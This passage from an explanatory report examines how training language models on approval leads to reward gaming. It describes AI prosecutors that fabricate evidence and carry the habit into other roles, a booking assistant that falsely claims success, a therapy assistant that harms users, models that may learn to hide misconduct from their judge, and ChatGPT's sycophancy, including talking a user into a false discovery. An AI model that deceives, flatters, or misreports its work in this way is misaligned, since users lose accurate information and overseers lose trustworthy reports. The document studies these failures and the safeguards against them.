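This is largely because the juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so the juror had little reason to doubt the video. Under the earlier rule for when false claims are worth making, the chance of being caught was close to zero. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented, but its reward didn't depend on honesty.

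Wei and colleagues sorted the speeches by 42 methods of persuasion, 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned, and measured which were associated with larger changes in belief across 8,800 trials. They adjusted for how easy each case was and for the model and instructions used. Fabrication, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the methods most closely associated with success. Logical argument and anchoring, which sets an early reference point for later judgements, were also associated with larger changes. These correlations don't prove that any method caused the change, but they do show that the reward didn't inherently favour honest methods over dishonest ones.

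When asked afterwards whether a claim they had fabricated was a true fact about the case, the models acting as prosecutors sometimes said it was, and they did so more often as training went on. They also made this mistake more often when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. Some of the fabrication therefore looks more like losing track of the truth than like lying, though it misleads the juror in both cases.

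The habit also carried over to other jobs. Without further training, the models trained as prosecutors played a seller persuading someone to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient on how to have more energy. In both jobs they invented substantially more claims than before their training as prosecutors, and the number more than doubled for the model with 8 billion parameters. Nutritionist is a service occupation, so giving the models a service role didn't prevent the habit they had learned as prosecutors.

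### What the safeguards achieved

Williams et al. and Wei et al. both tried to keep the benefits of training on people's reactions without the deception. The attempts with disappointing results kept the original reward and added something to it.

Adding examples of safe behaviour to the therapy assistant's training data did little to stop it harming users, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the data. They did improve its scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Instructions and clean examples also had no lasting effect in the courtroom. Prosecutors that first imitated honest speeches by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini started out using fewer misaligned methods but soon returned to them when the reward depended only on belief. Some listed the forbidden methods in their reasoning and then used them.

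Filtering the training data worked better. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations, which often reduced bad behaviour and could stop the booking assistant from falsely claiming success. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. For example, it suggested to someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading so many subtitles might be tiring. The Indian insurance agents got around the commission disclosure rule in much the same way.

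Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each misaligned method it used in a trial, so a misaligned method increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 points. Prosecutors trained with instructions and this penalty used 57 percent fewer misaligned methods in the smaller model and 55 percent fewer in the larger one.

The best trade-off came from combining the penalty with instructions and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini. Misaligned methods fell by 72 and 61 percent, while the change in the juror's belief grew by 31 and 49 percent. The prosecutors still became more persuasive, though by less than when they were trained on belief alone.

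Prosecutors' use of coercive methods, such as telling the juror what to conclude, fell more than their distortion of facts. The design of the penalty may be partly responsible, because it penalized fabrication only once, however many claims a prosecutor invented. The judge that imposed the penalties also measured the results, so some of the improvement could come from prosecutors learning to hide misconduct from it. That probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because human experts agreed with 95 percent of the judge's verdicts on 30 speeches, including some by prosecutors trained with penalties.

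Another approach was to train the prosecutors to recognize fabricated claims. They became nearly perfect at it but kept using about as many misaligned methods as before. They still made claims they could recognize as false while those claims earned a reward.

### Does the role or the reward predict gaming?

The helping roles did not produce milder gaming than the persuasive ones, which suggests that occupations are a poor guide to how the models behave. The model acting as a booking assistant lied to its customers, while those acting as salesmen mostly wrote more attractive pitches and misrepresented the product in fewer than 4 percent of them. Those acting as prosecutors, however, fabricated evidence in most trials, so the persuasive roles alone span almost the full range of severity.

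These results don't show that service roles are worse, because the studies used different training methods and amounts of training, and the booking assistant's users couldn't see its mistakes. A stronger test is to compare cases where the role stayed the same but something about the raters or the reward changed.

| Role | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, in Wei and colleagues | The juror became stubborn instead of neutral | Trials with fabricated evidence rose from 73% to nearly 100% |
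| Prosecutor, in Wei and colleagues | Misaligned methods lowered the reward | They became less than half as common |
| Therapy assistant, in Williams and colleagues | The user rewarded honest advice instead of encouragement | It gave appropriate advice |
| Political candidate, in El and Zou | The audience had demographic profiles instead of life stories | The average rise in disinformation went from 25% to zero |
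| Shopping assistant, in Liang and colleagues | Raters knew how the purchase turned out | Regret was 23% instead of 64% |

In every row, the behaviour changed a good deal although the job stayed the same. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the reward affects behaviour within a role, and they fit the results from the Athens taxis. The best match for an assistant may therefore be a worker in any job whose customers reward the same things as the assistant's users and can check as little of the work.

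The role still affects which kind of gaming gets approval. A booking assistant can hide a failed booking because the customer doesn't see the reservation system, and a therapy assistant can agree with the user because he has already revealed what he wants to do. What the rater knows and wants often depends on the job, so someone who knew only the job title could guess some of these differences.

A role might also affect a model's behavior independently of the reward. Language models learn from human writing, in which salesmen exaggerate and doctors are careful, so telling a model that it is a salesman could make it exaggerate even before any training on approval. The four studies don't isolate this effect because they never train different roles with the same reward.

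The reward doesn't explain everything either. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose most with the audience that rewarded its training least. The models trained as prosecutors also fabricated claims when giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do. An assistant's behaviour in one job can thus depend on what its developer rewarded in another. Doctors and salesmen offer no close equivalent, because a doctor who once sold cars has since had years of medical training.

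### What simulated audiences and small models leave open

A simulated customer may reward things that a real one would ignore or dislike. In El and Zou's experiments, the customer saw only the competing pitches, so it couldn't compare them with the product. A real customer might already know the product, read its reviews, or return it if the pitch was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could reduce the problem by penalizing invented information in this way.

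Simulated raters could also understate the effect of training on approval. People get tired, enjoy flattery and may be lonely, and a language model playing a character may imitate these weaknesses badly. Wen and colleagues tested trained models on real people and found the models' errors harder to spot, although a flaw in the training makes the size of that effect doubtful. Williams and colleagues point out that collecting feedback from real people on the harmful conversations in their study would raise ethical problems.

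The data on human preferences suggest that ordinary raters are less extreme than the simulated ones. Ordinary raters slightly favour agreement but also favour truth, whereas a simulated user may give a thumbs up to a response that encourages a relapse. But if even 2 percent of real users give that kind of feedback, an average over all raters is a poor guide to how an assistant will learn to treat those users.

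The trained models were also small. Those in the three role-playing experiments had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and the leading assistants of 2026 are far more capable. A more capable model might keep track of the evidence and fabricate less by accident, but it might also find lies that raters are less likely to notice. The prosecutor with 14 billion parameters showed a similar pattern to the smaller ones, but this range of sizes is too narrow to predict how a much larger model would behave. Wei and colleagues also cite a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers in a simulated vending business. The test shows that large models can use such tactics in a role, but not how much training on approval contributes.

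The three role-playing experiments rewarded little besides the audience's reaction, whereas companies usually combine approval with other signals, as DeepSeek did. The penalty in the courtroom experiment shows that one additional signal can change the results a lot. These experiments therefore show the risks of training on reactions alone more than they predict how a typical assistant will behave.

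### The missing experiment

None of the four studies uses the same method to train the same model in both a service role and a persuasive role. Doing so would separate the job a worker believes he has from the response he is paid to get, which human occupations nearly always combine.

Researchers could use the café as a test by giving several copies of the same model the same facts about the plan, including the twelve seats and the 300 customers. They would tell half the copies that they are business advisers and the other half that they sell café equipment. Within each half, they would reward some copies based on the owner's rating of the conversation and the others based on whether she buys an oven. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of training steps and how much the owner can check.

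| | Reward from her rating | Reward from her purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Told that it is an adviser | The usual assistant | An adviser on hidden commission |
| Told that it is a salesman | A salesman paid for satisfaction | The usual salesman |

After training, all the copies would talk to new café owners, and the researchers would count compliments, invented facts and failures to warn about the seats. If the advisers behaved alike whatever had earned their reward, and differently from the salesmen, the role would be the better predictor. The reward would be the better predictor if the copies rewarded for sales behaved alike whatever their job title. The effect of the role could also depend on the reward, so that being told it is an adviser might restrain a model rewarded for ratings but not one rewarded for sales.

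The same copies could then swap jobs without more training, as the prosecutors did. This would show whether a copy that was honest as an adviser stays honest when it has to sell. The last group of owners should be real people who can later find out whether the advice was sound.

A small version would take little computing time. El and Zou's entire set of experiments took about 75 hours on single high-end chips. Finding enough real café owners and waiting to see which cafés survive would take much longer.

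## Which occupations deployed assistants have resembled so far

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, after training it on the ratings of real users. Simulated customers can't show what happens when a company does this. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun flattering users, and published two accounts of what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

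OpenAI trains its models on reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory of users, and included fresher data.

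Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Automated tests before the release generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy, yet no test in the release process measured it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

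The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By then the model's personality was a big news story, and Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had contacted him about it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying," according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

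In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, listen more to its expert testers, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when users liked the new model.

### What the rollback says about doctors and salesmen

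Someone who compares assistants to the persuasion industries can point to how OpenAI trained and launched its model. The company rewarded the model for users' immediate reactions, and the model became more flattering. OpenAI then chose which version to launch much as an editor chooses a headline.

Those who prefer the comparison with doctors and teachers can answer that approval did little harm while other signals outweighed it, just as exams and infection counts limit how far a school or hospital can pursue approval. OpenAI also treated the flattery as a fault, whereas advertisers don't usually apologize for a slogan that tested well.

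The training shows how a model responds to ratings, while the apology shows how managers respond to a scandal. A car dealership may also discipline a salesman after his customers go to the newspapers, but that doesn't show that selling cars is a caring profession. The first two days of the update therefore matter more than the rollback for predicting what approval does to a model.

But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs ratings, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

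No occupation can change how all its members behave as quickly as OpenAI changed ChatGPT. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update reached them in two days, and OpenAI reversed it the following week. A flaw in an assistant can therefore do more harm before anyone notices it, but a fix also spreads faster than any reform of a profession.

Users liked the model in tests but complained about it a few days later, possibly because compliments become tiresome with repetition, which ratings of single replies don't capture. Users could also see the flattery. If the model had instead stopped warning café owners about their seats, few of them would have known there was anything to complain about.

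### How often assistants approve of what people did

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked for this less visible kind of sycophancy. They gave 11 models three sets of texts:

- 3,027 requests for everyday personal advice.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case the forum had decided that they had.
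- 6,560 statements describing something harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The models took the poster's side in 51 percent of the Reddit disputes. When they clearly approved or disapproved of a harmful act, they approved 47 percent of the time.

The paper's best-known result, that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, is a gap in percentage points. Among replies to the advice requests that took a clear position, people approved in 39 percent and the models in 87 percent on average, a gap of 48 points. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people, while a 49 percent increase would have put them at only 58 percent. The 49 seems to be the average of the gaps for the three sets of texts, which were 48, 51 and 47 points. Press reports have also mixed up the two measures. The Decoder, for example, wrote "49 percent more often"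 in its article and gave percentage points under its chart.

Most replies took no clear position, and these percentages leave them out. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists the number of replies of each kind, so readers can calculate each kind's share of all replies to the advice requests.

| Who replied | Clearly approved | Clearly disapproved | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
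| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

Counted this way, the models approved about twice as often as people and disapproved about one-sixth as often. The rarity of objections is more worrying because, as with the café's twelve seats, the user can't recover a warning the model never gave. It also resembles how the doctors avoid subjects their patients may resent.

The models differed widely on the Reddit disputes. According to The Decoder, Google's Gemini sided with the poster 18 percent of the time and Alibaba's Qwen 79 percent. American financial firms also differ widely in their rates of misconduct, so a customer learns more from knowing the firm than from knowing the trade. Users may likewise learn more from knowing which assistant they are using than from knowing that it is an AI assistant.

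### Strangers on Reddit as the human standard

The people in this comparison are not professionals. Cheng and colleagues took 39 of the 3,027 human answers to the advice requests from newspaper-style advice columnists and the rest from Reddit, where they generally used the top-voted comment.

Those votes come from bystanders as well as the person who asked, so a commenter can win approval by being rude to the poster if the rudeness entertains everyone else. In one of the paper's examples, a human reply calls a person with feelings for a younger colleague toxic and deluded. A therapist who talked to patients that way would lose them. These commenters also compete for approval, but from a different audience, which makes them more like entertainers than advisers.

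Advisers who face the person they advise would probably approve more often than Reddit users do, so the gap between them and the models would be smaller, though its size is a guess. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings on the disputes held up when they used paid online workers as the standard instead, but those workers don't face the person either. They also caution that the forum's norms may be those of a particular population.

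The researchers picked only posts that the forum had condemned, so the human approval rate was zero by design. Even a careful reader who occasionally disagreed with the forum would have scored above zero. Such disagreement can't easily account for a rate of 79 percent, but it could account for some of Gemini's 18 percent.

We can't tell from this evidence whether the models agree more than a doctor, a teacher or an insurance agent would. To find out, researchers would have to give the same requests to people in those jobs.

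### What agreement does to the person who gets it

Cheng and colleagues then tested how approval affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, such as a man who told his family at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. They then read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to regard their behaviour as either reasonable or unjustified.

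The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the supportive reply than after the critical one. All answers were on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
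| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the imagined disputes. Three quarters of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read support.

People who were told that the reply came from an AI trusted it less than an identical reply labeled as human, but it changed their views about as much. The supportive replies seldom considered how the other person might feel, which may partly explain why fewer people apologized.

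People rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality and trusted their source more. In the live conversations and the first experiment, they were also 13 percent more willing to use the same assistant again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologize.

The experiments have no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of each difference comes from support making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The supportive version was more realistic than the critical one, which was harsher than any normal assistant. When the researchers gave ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations, both approved about as often as the version instructed to be supportive.

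Given that harshness, the preference for support looks rather small. In the live conversations, an assistant told to find the user's conduct morally unacceptable was rated less than half a point lower for quality, out of seven. Most people apparently tolerate criticism from a polite assistant fairly well. But even a slight preference is enough to shape training, as the headline tests at Upworthy showed.

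### Whether sycophancy has fallen

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, since an assistant can also err by discouraging people.

Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists preliminary results from tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 with real users, in which sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

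Cheng and colleagues' counts give a more complicated picture. They tested GPT-5 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released several months before the bad update. The table gives shares of all replies.

| Text | Reply | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | Clearly approved | 19% | 39% |
| | Clearly disapproved | 2% | 4% |
| Harmful acts | Clearly approved | 15% | 4% |
| | Clearly disapproved | 7% | 3% |

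GPT-5 approved of harmful acts much less often than GPT-4o, but it also condemned them less often, because it usually took no clear position. It approved twice as often as GPT-4o when people asked for everyday advice. A company that tested only whether its model endorsed harmful acts would conclude that the model had become less sycophantic, while a user asking for everyday advice might notice the opposite. Approval isn't always a mistake, though, since some of the people asking for everyday advice had surely behaved well.

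Assistants do better on tests that openly ask them for a verdict. Researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 questions in which someone describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, defends it and asks whether it is all right. *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини, says that chatbots challenged the behaviour about nine times out of ten. They did worse in morally grey areas. One user had been telling his parents about his siblings' bad habits with money and wondered whether it was natural that they now trusted him more. Qwen called this healthy and mature, while Claude pointed out several warning signs.

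The test used models that were at least a year old, so it can't show how the leading assistants of late 2026 behave. According to the same article, Google's newest Gemini model still misses the company's target for a well-balanced system.

Some assistants now seem to take a more conciliatory tone when challenged but keep to the facts. In TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini*, a reporter pretended to be an expert and made false claims about climate change to ChatGPT. ChatGPT first called the challenge fair, but later said "No" and kept to the scientific consensus. When the reporter threatened to leave, it apologized for being too defensive without fully conceding the argument. The tutor in the café example would behave similarly. However, this was one person's informal test, and the same article cites a report by UNESCO and University College London in which many models quickly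 abandoned correct climate facts when users objected.

Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes an October 2026 conference paper whose authors found separate patterns inside language models for flattery, for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with good reason. They could strengthen or weaken each one with little effect on the others, so a developer could remove the compliments that embarrassed OpenAI and leave the sycophantic agreement in place. Users would then find the assistant harder to distrust, because they would lose flattery as a warning sign.

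### What the business rewards

A company can earn money from an assistant by selling subscriptions, showing advertisements, or taking a commission when a user buys something the assistant recommended. Commission would put the assistant in the position of the Indian insurance agents. Advertising would reward it for holding people's attention, as it rewards a television channel or a social media feed.

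An assistant sold by subscription looks the most like a tutor, because the customer can leave at the end of the month if she finds out that the service has let her down. But participants in Cheng's experiments were keener to return to the assistant that told them they were right, so the agreement that makes the advice bad can also keep a customer subscribed. If she never apologizes to her sister because the assistant took her side, she may never learn that the advice was bad.

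How a company earns its money affects a model only if it influences the training or the choice of which version to release. This can happen at OpenAI in at least one way, because the company looks at usage patterns as well as ratings when it tries a new model on a small group. A version that people use more may look like an improvement even if flattery is the reason. OpenAI's promise to favour long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that becomes irritating, but it will do less about a mistaken belief that the user is happy to keep.

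Companies have also adopted rules that discourage overuse and dependence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it, and ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after long sessions. A business that cared only about attention would have little reason to do this unless it feared regulators, parents or the courts, and OpenAI has reason to consider all three.

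Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct sycophancy, because users prefer sycophantic assistants and developers gain from keeping users. They want regulators to require tests of models' behaviour before release. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is a partial counterexample, since no regulator ordered it. But OpenAI was responding to complaints, and people complain only about behaviour they notice.

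The pressure may also come from customers who complain about honesty. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former manager at Microsoft, claimed that developers deliberately used RLHF to make a model sycophantic after users reacted badly to its frank assessments of their personalities. If he is right, the developers behaved like the professor who drops the hard exercises because his students dislike them. This is one man's account, and it doesn't show how common such decisions are.

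### From compliments to false beliefs

On the four-degree scale, the compliments in the April 2025 update belong at the second degree, where only the presentation changes. The advice that Cheng and colleagues measured often reaches the third. A reply that omits the other person's side of a quarrel is worse advice, and the models left out open disapproval far more often than people did. The third degree is the most serious one measured across many deployed models, and the best evidence on doctors and teachers goes no further either.

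The evidence for the fourth degree is mostly individual cases. In May 2025, after OpenAI withdrew its update, a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks spent three weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery with consequences for global security. El País' *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón*, drawing on CNN's review of the conversations, describes how ChatGPT found new arguments whenever Brooks had doubts and told him that people might reject the idea because it was revolutionary. He contacted security agencies to warn them. The claims began to look false when he put them to Gemini.

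That is deception, judged by its effect. It also goes further than the insurance agents' habit of agreeing with a customer's mistake, because Brooks repeatedly questioned his belief and the assistant talked him back into it, inventing mathematics over three weeks. The timing suggests that restoring the earlier model had not removed the problem, though one case can't show how often it occurred.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found cases in which the assistant had undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Users initially rated some of these conversations favourably, as the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment did before they learned what they had bought.

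The most serious claims come from lawsuits. One alleges that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide, and another alleges that ChatGPT validated a teenager's suicidal thoughts. If courts confirm them, these failures would be far worse than those of an ordinary salesman, who has a commercial interest in keeping his customers alive. Both claims are still allegations, and proving them would not show how many of the hundreds of millions of other users received similar replies.
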